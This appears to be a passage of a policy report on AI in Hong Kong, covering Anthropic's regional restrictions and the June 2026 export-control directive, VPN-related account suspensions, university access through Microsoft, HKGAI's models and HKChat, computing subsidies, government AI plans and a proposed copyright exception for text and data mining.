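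Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, says that most of its changes were meant to clarify existing rules. This is largely true of the regional policy. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) states that the May and November lists of supported regions are identical, correcting reports that Anthropic had just introduced the restrictions. Hong Kong was already unsupported, and the main ownership rule dates from September 2025.

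However, the wording has become more explicit. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) used the example of a business more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. The 2026 text also mentions individuals as owners. A Singapore start-up majority-owned by an individual from Hong Kong might have seemed eligible in 2025, but it would be hard to read the current text that way.

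### Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and the June directive

International banks in Hong Kong began withdrawing Claude well before the November text. Goldman Sachs withdrew it from its Hong Kong staff in April 2026, and JPMorgan removed it from the list of AI tools approved for its staff in the city in June. *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the removal to Anthropic's licensing terms. Both banks are American, so they are eligible themselves, but their Hong Kong staff are not, as with the first employee in the table.

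The JPMorgan news came out on 18 June and is easily confused with the American government's restriction of Anthropic's newest models six days earlier. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence for something it could otherwise supply without one. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners working at Anthropic, could access the Fable and Mythos models. The law firm called the extension of export controls to AI models and to access to them unprecedented.

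Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models stayed available. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. The company considered the problem narrow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the dispute was hard for outsiders to judge because the government had not published the order.

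The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Hong Kong's status did not change, because Anthropic did not support the city before or after the directive. The licensing terms that JPMorgan cited as its reason also still applied after the directive ended.

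The directive matters to Hong Kong companies mainly as a precedent, because it showed that the US government can cut off a model within hours, even in places that the developer supports. A bank in Singapore or London faces that risk too, but a Hong Kong firm that uses Gemini has to consider both the US government's decisions and Google's.

### The account suspensions of October 2026

In early October 2026, people who had been using Claude through virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through a server elsewhere so that the user appears to be in another country, began to report that Anthropic had closed their accounts. Users in Hong Kong and Russia were among those who lost access. Jin (2026), in *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN*, reported that Anthropic had not announced a policy change. Черкесова, in *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude*, suggested that the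 company might be enforcing its regional limits more strictly.

That explanation is plausible, but the reports come from users, who often cannot tell why a company has closed their account. Anthropic also closes accounts for fraud, misuse and being under age. *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude bans (袁, 2026), describes a user in mainland China who had kept his account for more than a year and expected a ban because of his location. Anthropic instead closed it because he seemed to be under 18. The history also reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans and won about 42,000 appeals, or roughly one in ten. None of these figures is specific to Hong Kong or to breaches of regional restrictions.

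Anthropic may also ask for identity documents after someone connects from an unsupported region. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said they lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. Nationality is not one of the policy's three tests, so a Hong Kong citizen who lives and works in London for a British-owned company should be eligible, but she may have to convince Anthropic that she lives there.

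### Other ways to reach the models

People in Hong Kong have used three main routes to models whose makers do not support the city, and some routes are much more secure than others.

The most dependable route is to buy from a cloud provider that holds its own right to sell a model. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud on its own terms, and it kept serving eligible Hong Kong customers after OpenAI tightened its API block in July 2024. A company in Hong Kong can therefore have a proper contract for GPT models, even though OpenAI itself will not open an account there. This does not work for Claude, because Anthropic's regional policy also covers cloud sales.

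Third-party apps are easier for individuals. Some offer models from several developers under one subscription, and Poe, made by the American company Quora, was popular early on in Hong Kong. Users of these apps depend on the operator's account with each model's developer. From 20 November 2026, OpenAI requires services that give people direct access to its models to get its approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Some apps could therefore lose their OpenAI models. Using an app also means that another company may see what users type, which matters if they paste in customer records.

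VPNs are the least secure option. Using one does not change a user's location or make an ineligible user eligible, and a supplier that notices the VPN use can close the account, along with any work stored in it. A student may accept that risk, but a bank hardly can, because it would be knowingly breaking the supplier's terms, and the SFC already expects licensed corporations to vet their suppliers and prepare for an interruption.

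Many people use other models instead, which Gemini, the Chinese models and the chatbot from the publicly funded centre HKGAI have made easier. How well these work as substitutes depends on the task. Someone translating a letter will hardly notice the difference, but a programmer whose team has built its tools around Claude Code may lose weeks switching.

### How the universities got ChatGPT

Hong Kong's universities had to decide early whether students should use these models, and then how to provide them when OpenAI did not serve the city.

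In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, the University of Hong Kong (HKU) initially banned students from using ChatGPT or other AI tools in classes, coursework or assessments unless the teacher had given written permission. It would treat unauthorised use as potential plagiarism. HKU presented the ban as temporary while it worked out a longer-term policy.

Other universities gave teachers more say. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) let instructors decide whether to allow ChatGPT in their courses. The Chinese University of Hong Kong drew up four options: no AI, AI with prior permission, AI with acknowledgement, and free use. If a teacher did not specify an option, students could not use AI.

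HKU reversed its position within months. For the academic year that began in September 2023, it accepted generative AI in teaching and gave staff and students free access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Students at first had only 20 prompts a month. HKU also began to treat using AI well as a skill to teach, alongside writing and speaking. HKUST had launched its own ChatGPT service in mid-2023, also through Microsoft's cloud.

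These services work similarly. The university signs a contract with the cloud provider and builds a website where students log in with their university accounts. The site passes each question to the model through the API and returns the answer. The university pays for usage, so it can set quotas. It can also choose which models to offer and what records to keep. Students don't need an OpenAI account, an overseas phone number or a VPN.

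A campus service also makes access fairer. Under a ban, or with no official service, students with the money and technical knowledge to get around the restrictions gain the most. A campus service lets teachers set assignments that use AI, knowing that the whole class can do them.

The universities' solution depended on Microsoft's right to sell OpenAI's models in Hong Kong. A university that tried to do the same with Claude would fail two of Anthropic's tests, because both the institution and most of its students are in the city. A Hong Kong university researcher on sabbatical in California would also be excluded when working as an employee of the university.

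### Are the restrictions justified?

Anthropic has explained its position more fully than OpenAI. Its 2025 announcement cited legal, regulatory and security risks. It argued that companies under the control of authoritarian governments may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers want, and could use Claude to build things that end up helping a hostile military. Its other main argument concerned distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as 袁 recounts.

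Both arguments are about China in general, and they fit Hong Kong less well than the mainland. The mainland's National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, does not apply in Hong Kong. But the National Security Law that Beijing imposed in 2020 does apply, and its implementing rules give the police wide powers to demand information in national security cases. The United States also stopped distinguishing Hong Kong from the mainland in its export controls in 2020. An American company's lawyers might well find it safer to treat the two alike.

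Excluding all of Hong Kong is also cruder but much easier to enforce than checking who owns each customer. Thousands of mainland companies have subsidiaries in the city, so if Anthropic supported it, the company would have to find out which customers there had mainland owners. It already has this problem elsewhere. Ant and ByteDance allegedly reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries, cloud services and VPNs, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

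Critics object that the restriction punishes organisations that are not fronts for the Chinese military, such as a Hong Kong hospital or an American bank's local office. The ownership test could exclude mainland-controlled companies and still admit these organisations, as it is meant to do in Singapore. The restriction also hurts the city as a financial centre. Banks run teams across Asia, and if analysts in Singapore can use a tool that their colleagues in Hong Kong cannot, managers have a reason to hire in Singapore instead. One missing model is unlikely to outweigh Hong Kong's tax, talent and closeness to mainland clients. The harm would be greater if Google also blocked Hong Kong, or if Claude stayed clearly better at work that banks care about.

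The objection is strongest against the rule for Hong Kong companies' staff abroad. An employee in London is under British law, and her use of Claude creates no data centre or office in Hong Kong. Anthropic would presumably answer that her employer can still be put under pressure at home and can have her send the results back. This is a real risk for some companies, but the rule also covers companies for which the risk seems small, such as a family-owned toy exporter.

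On a more hopeful view, Hong Kong could become a base for both American and Chinese AI. Its internet is largely open, mainland rules on generative AI do not apply to purely local services, and companies can already use Gemini and DeepSeek side by side. Few other cities have as many people who know both markets. A Hong Kong firm could compare the two countries' models on the same task, or help mainland companies expand abroad and foreign companies adapt to China.

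This plan's weakness is that Hong Kong controls only part of it. The city can keep its own rules open, but it cannot make OpenAI or Anthropic sell there, and closer ties with Chinese AI could make American companies more cautious. A business that wants to use both American and Chinese models would be wise to build its software so that it can switch models at short notice.

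## What is Hong Kong building for itself?

Hong Kong's main attempt to make its own AI is a family of language models from HKGAI, the centre that drafted the Digital Policy Office's guideline. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology set up HKGAI with four other institutions in October 2023, and the university's provost, Guo Yike, directs it. The government funds the centre through InnoHK, a programme for research centres. Sun Dong, the technology secretary, estimated the centre's research and operating costs at about HK$235 million (US$30 million), according to The Star's *Hong Kong’s HKChat raises AI expectations as 90,000 users join app* (2025).

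HKGAI's first product to attract attention was a writing assistant for civil servants. Sun's bureau was testing it in July 2024, the month OpenAI tightened its block on Hong Kong, and he planned to offer it to the rest of the government that year. The assistant, now called HKPilot, drafts official documents, and a companion tool writes meeting minutes. By March 2026, nearly 50,000 civil servants in roughly 100 departments had joined trials of the two tools, according to The Star's *HKGAI to launch world’s first governed AI agent network amid OpenClaw frenzy* (2026). That is about a quarter of the civil service, though some may have tried the tools only once or twice.

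### How HKGAI made V1 from a DeepSeek model

HKGAI released its first language model, HKGAI V1, in February 2025. It built the model by further training one of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so HKGAI could copy their parameters, the billions of numbers that are set during training and hold a model's knowledge. HKGAI therefore did not have to repeat pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of training.

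HKGAI says it fine-tuned all of the model's parameters, which is more thorough and more expensive than training a small add-on. It also connected the model to a search system, so that answers about bus times or new regulations do not depend on what the model learned in training.

Further training can teach a model local facts, make its Cantonese more natural, and change its tone and what it refuses to answer. It does not change the model's design or size, so V1 costs about as much to run as the DeepSeek model. Most of V1's general knowledge and reasoning ability comes from DeepSeek, as do any errors and biases that the further training does not correct. However, HKGAI runs its own copy, so using V1 does not in itself send users' questions to DeepSeek.

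A separate Cantonese project, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), shows how developers can divide this work into stages:

1. They continued pre-training an existing model on Cantonese and Hong Kong text, which added local knowledge.
2. They added a "chat vector", which is the difference between the parameters of a basic model and those of its chatbot version. This gave the retrained model the ability to follow instructions without any more training.
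3. They fine-tuned the model on example answers, which added skills such as translation.

Local training is useful because Cantonese and Mandarin speakers cannot understand each other's speech, and most written Chinese follows Mandarin grammar and vocabulary. Developers therefore have much less Cantonese text to train on. *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (2025) tested models on about 26,700 multiple-choice questions, many of them about Hong Kong, and on translation between Mandarin and Cantonese. DeepSeek-V3 did best on the questions but got only about 75% right.

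That result shows that the DeepSeek model had gaps, but the comparison did not include V1, so it does not show whether HKGAI filled them. HKGAI has reported that V1 beats general-purpose models on culturally sensitive questions about Hong Kong, but HKGAI built that test itself.

### HKChat and the V3 model

HKGAI released its public chatbot, HKChat, in November 2025. It is free, works in Cantonese, Mandarin and English, and specialises in local information such as bus arrivals, weather and laws. About 90,000 people signed up in the first week, and it briefly topped Apple's chart of free apps in Hong Kong.

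Growth has since slowed sharply. HKChat had just over 720,000 registered users in mid-March 2026 and nearly 750,000 in early June, according to HKGAI's *Agentic Hong Kong* (2026). New registrations therefore fell from an average of about 5,600 a day over the winter to fewer than 400 a day in the spring. The total is still large for a city of 7.5 million, but it counts everyone who has ever registered, whether or not they still use the app.

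In its first week, users complained most about how slow it was. V1 searches several times before answering, which can make answers more accurate but uses a lot of computing power. Guo told The Star that HKGAI did not have enough computing power and that mainland alternatives were "equally expensive". He had no plans to charge users and said the centre would rely on donations. He was also considering selling companies access to the model.

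The successor, HKGAI V3, came out on 3 June 2026. HKGAI says its agents can work for up to 28 hours without interruption, almost a hundred times longer than before, and that it compresses tokens more than ten times as efficiently. The launch announcement gave no accuracy scores and did not name the model V3 was based on.

Guo argued at the launch that technical benchmarks are no longer enough to judge a model, and that localisation and security compliance make the real difference (Li, 2026, *Hong Kong updates its first homegrown AI model*). He has a point, since a model can be excellent at mathematics and still misunderstand a Hong Kong tenancy agreement. But researchers can test local knowledge too, and an independent score would be the best evidence that HKGAI's approach works.

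Hong Kong's need for its own model is less clear than it was in 2023, when a local model could fill an obvious gap in Cantonese. Current open-weight models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 cover many languages without extra training, so *CantoneseLLM v2* finds that the case for local models now rests less on ability and more on control. A government that runs its own model keeps officials' drafts on its own servers, and no foreign supplier can switch the model off. But it could get much of that control by running an unmodified open-weight model, without the cost of retraining.

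### How does HKChat answer political questions?

There is little public evidence on this. DeepSeek's own chatbot avoids subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown or repeats Beijing's position on them, and some of this is built into the model's parameters. Further training can change this behaviour. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on these subjects.

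HKGAI could have done the same, left DeepSeek's behaviour alone, or made the model more cautious. Guo says a model needs to be aligned with "local regulations and societal values". Hong Kong's regulations include the National Security Law, so a cautious developer might well avoid some topics.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic independent test of HKChat. A good test would put the same questions to HKChat and the unmodified DeepSeek model in all three languages, and compare their refusals as well as their answers. Independent testing matters more for HKChat than for most chatbots because the government paid for its development and promotes it to residents.

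### What InnoHK has produced

HKGAI is one of 16 AI and robotics laboratories that InnoHK funds, with about 1,200 researchers between them. A local university or research body sets up a centre as a separate company, usually with partners from the mainland or overseas. The government then pays for its research for several years and reviews the results. Most of the centres are at the Science Park in the New Territories.

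The programme also covers energy, materials, advanced manufacturing and sustainable development. A third group of eight centres, for these fields, opened in September 2026 with about HK$2.5 billion, according to People's Daily Online's *HKSAR gov't launches 3rd InnoHK research cluster* (2026). That averages roughly HK$310 million each, so HKGAI is not unusually expensive for an InnoHK centre.

Some of the other AI centres have produced tools for narrower tasks than HKGAI's:

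- The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute in Hong Kong, built a medical model that works with both text and images. Hospitals in Hong Kong and on the mainland use it. Its director says it greatly reduces the time needed to write surgical reports and also shortens ultrasound scans of the heart, as the government's news service reported in September 2026, without giving figures for either.
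- The Multi-Scale Medical Robotics Center works on surgical robots. In 2024, researchers from Hong Kong and ETH Zurich showed that a doctor in Zurich could steer a magnetic endoscope through the stomach of a live pig in Hong Kong, more than 9,000 kilometres away. The pig trial showed that the remote connection was fast enough for the task, but not that the procedure was safe for patients.
- The Hong Kong Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Centre opened a training hub for humanoid robots on 15 October 2026. Robots practise there in simulations of real jobs in factories, shops and warehouses. The hub has seven technology partners and eight that supply scenarios, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong sets up facility to promote industrial use of embodied AI* (2026), but it is too new to have results.

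### Cyberport's supercomputer and the HK$3 billion subsidy

Most of these projects need more computing power than a university department can afford. The government's answer is the AI Supercomputing Centre, which opened in December 2024 at Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. Hong Kong has about 5,000 petaflops of AI computing power (one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), and the centre provides 60% of it, according to the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau's *Work on Promoting Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem Development and the “AI for All”* (2026).

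The centre's 3,000 petaflops are about the theoretical output of 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if the figure is for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, on chips with similar raw speed. Cyberport could therefore repeat that training run in about six weeks if it served no other users and ran as efficiently as DeepSeek did. The centre is big enough to adapt large models and train medium-sized ones, but far too small to compete with the leading American companies, some of which have hundreds of thousands of chips.

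A much larger site is under construction at Sandy Ridge, near the mainland border. The government expects it to provide 180,000 petaflops by 2032, or 36 times the city's current total. On the same assumption, its capacity would be similar to that of the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI was already running in Memphis in 2025.

The AI Subsidy Scheme, which began in October 2024, helps users pay for Cyberport's computing power. It has HK$3 billion for three years, including money for the computing centre's security and for attracting researchers and companies to the city. Universities, research centres, companies and government departments can apply. The government originally planned to pay up to 70% of the list price.

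Approvals started slowly, with five projects by February 2025, but passed 30 by mid-2026. The Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau listed 31 projects with signed agreements at the end of May:

| Applicant | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 14 | A model for designing proteins |
| Companies | 8 | An AI platform for mental wellness |
| Government departments and the HKMA | 7 | A police system that checks identities and detects deepfakes |
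| Other research centres | 2 | HKGAI's model for audio |

By then the scheme had awarded nearly HK$1.4 billion, or about HK$45 million per project. It had committed slightly less than half of its budget with just over half of its time gone, so money has not been the main constraint. The projects vary widely in ambition. One, which is useful but not frontier research, will help the Government Property Agency process applications for domestic appliances in government quarters.

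American chip controls are harder for Hong Kong to deal with. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, including Hong Kong. Nvidia then designed the H800, with slower connections between chips, to stay within the limits. HKGAI trained V1 on H800s, but the United States had restricted those too in October 2023, well before V1's release. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences case by case for some stronger chips, such as Nvidia's H200.

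Hong Kong therefore has three options: use chips already in the region, buy what Washington will license, or switch to mainland chips such as Huawei's. The last option avoids controls on exports from the United States, but developers may have to rewrite software they built for Nvidia chips. The Sandy Ridge target depends on getting enough chips from one of these sources, as well as on a building and a power supply.

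### What successive Policy Addresses promised

The Chief Executive sets out the government's plans each autumn in the Policy Address. The focus of recent addresses has shifted from building infrastructure to using AI widely, and then to managing its risks.

| Year | Main AI measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A supercomputing centre | Open since December 2024 |
| 2024 | A HK$10 billion fund to draw private investment into strategic industries, including AI | Due to launch by the end of 2026 |
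| 2025 | AI tools in at least 200 government procedures by the end of 2027 | Interim target of 100 procedures by the end of 2026 |
| 2026 | A seven-part risk strategy and HK$1 billion more for the subsidy scheme | Announced in September |

In 2025, Chief Executive John Lee called AI a core industry for the city's future. He also set up a team under the Deputy Chief Secretary to find government work that AI could speed up, such as issuing licences and answering enquiries. The number of procedures that use AI is easy to count but is a weak measure of success, because a department can add a chatbot to a slow process without making it faster. Comparing waiting times and error rates before and after would be more informative.

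The 2026 address keeps these plans and adds a governance structure. The Chief Secretary will coordinate the risk strategy, and a new AI commissioner in the Digital Policy Office will help other parts of the government carry it out, according to the government's news service. The government has also budgeted HK$50 million for more than 200 public AI courses and activities by early 2028, which it expects to benefit about 50,000 people.

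### The new institute and the AI+ committee

The Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute is a company wholly owned by the government. The 2025–26 Budget set aside HK$1 billion for it, and legislators approved the money in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, John Lee said it would start operating that month, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency, so it should just meet its target of opening in the second half of the year.

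The institute will do its own research, fund AI projects at universities, match companies that need AI with suppliers, and advise the government on governance and infrastructure. The extra HK$1 billion for the subsidy scheme will support the institute with advanced computing power. The institute's 14-member board, which took office in March, must approve major research and funding, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Institute*.

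Harry Shum, a former head of AI research at Microsoft, chairs the board, and Guo is a member. Shum also chairs the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Hong Kong has a small pool of senior AI researchers, so some overlap is hard to avoid. But the institute may have to decide whether to fund HKGAI or its competitors, so it will need firm rules on when board members step aside.

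The Committee on AI+ and Industry Development Strategy is supposed to work out how AI can change whole industries, starting with health and embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Paul Chan, the Financial Secretary, announced it in his February 2026 Budget and chairs it, with experts, academics and business representatives as members. He wrote on 7 June that it had been formed and would meet soon, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong pushes ahead with AI development* (2026). The committee does not appear to have published a strategy since. It has no research budget like the institute's, so its influence will depend largely on Chan, who controls the Budget.

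### A copyright exception for training AI

Copyright law is also an obstacle for developers in Hong Kong. Training a model on a newspaper's archive requires copying the articles, and copying a protected work without permission can infringe copyright even if nobody reads the copies. In July 2024 the government proposed an exception for text and data mining, which means copying works so that a computer can analyse them.

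The exception would cover both commercial and non-commercial uses. A company could train a chatbot on works it can lawfully access, and a historian could search thousands of novels for changes in vocabulary, without asking each copyright owner for permission. Clifford Chance's *Hong Kong government proposes to introduce copyright exception* (2024) explains that the exception would not apply if a licensing scheme was available for the work or if the owner had expressly opted out.

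The developer would have to buy a licence for the newspaper archive if the publisher sold them for AI training, and negotiate or leave the archive alone if the publisher had opted out. It could copy the articles freely only if the publisher had done neither. The exception would help most with material such as old web pages and forum posts, which are a good source of written Cantonese and whose owners rarely sell licences or think to opt out.

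The government received 62 written submissions, 24 of them from copyright owners, according to The Standard's *Public backs copyright exemptions to boost AI development*. Technology companies, lawyers and chambers of commerce mostly supported the exception, but copyright owners did not. Sony Music was among the opponents.

Copyright owners have good reasons to worry about an opt-out system. They must find out about it and act in time, which is easier for a record company than for a freelance illustrator. Opting out late may achieve little, because a developer cannot easily remove one song from a model already trained on it. But developers cannot in practice ask permission for millions of works. They can also move the training to Singapore or Japan, which already have broad exceptions, so a strict rule in Hong Kong might drive the work away without earning local artists any fees.

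The Director of Intellectual Property said that owners would only have to declare that they refuse to let others use their works, as Wong reported in *Copyright owners get to opt out amid AI law fears*. But it is unclear what would count as a declaration. A notice at the bottom of a web page is easy to write, but the software that collects training data may miss it. A standard machine-readable signal would be more reliable, though an artist can't attach one to copies of her work on other people's sites.

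*Hong Kong eyes bill on AI copyright exception* (Li, 2025) reported that the government planned to introduce the bill in the first half of 2025. In December 2025, AVIA (2025), a video industry association, was still discussing the exception as a proposal. No bill appears to have reached the Legislative Council by early December 2026. Until one passes, a local developer who trains AI on protected works must get a licence, rely on an existing exception that fits, or risk being sued.
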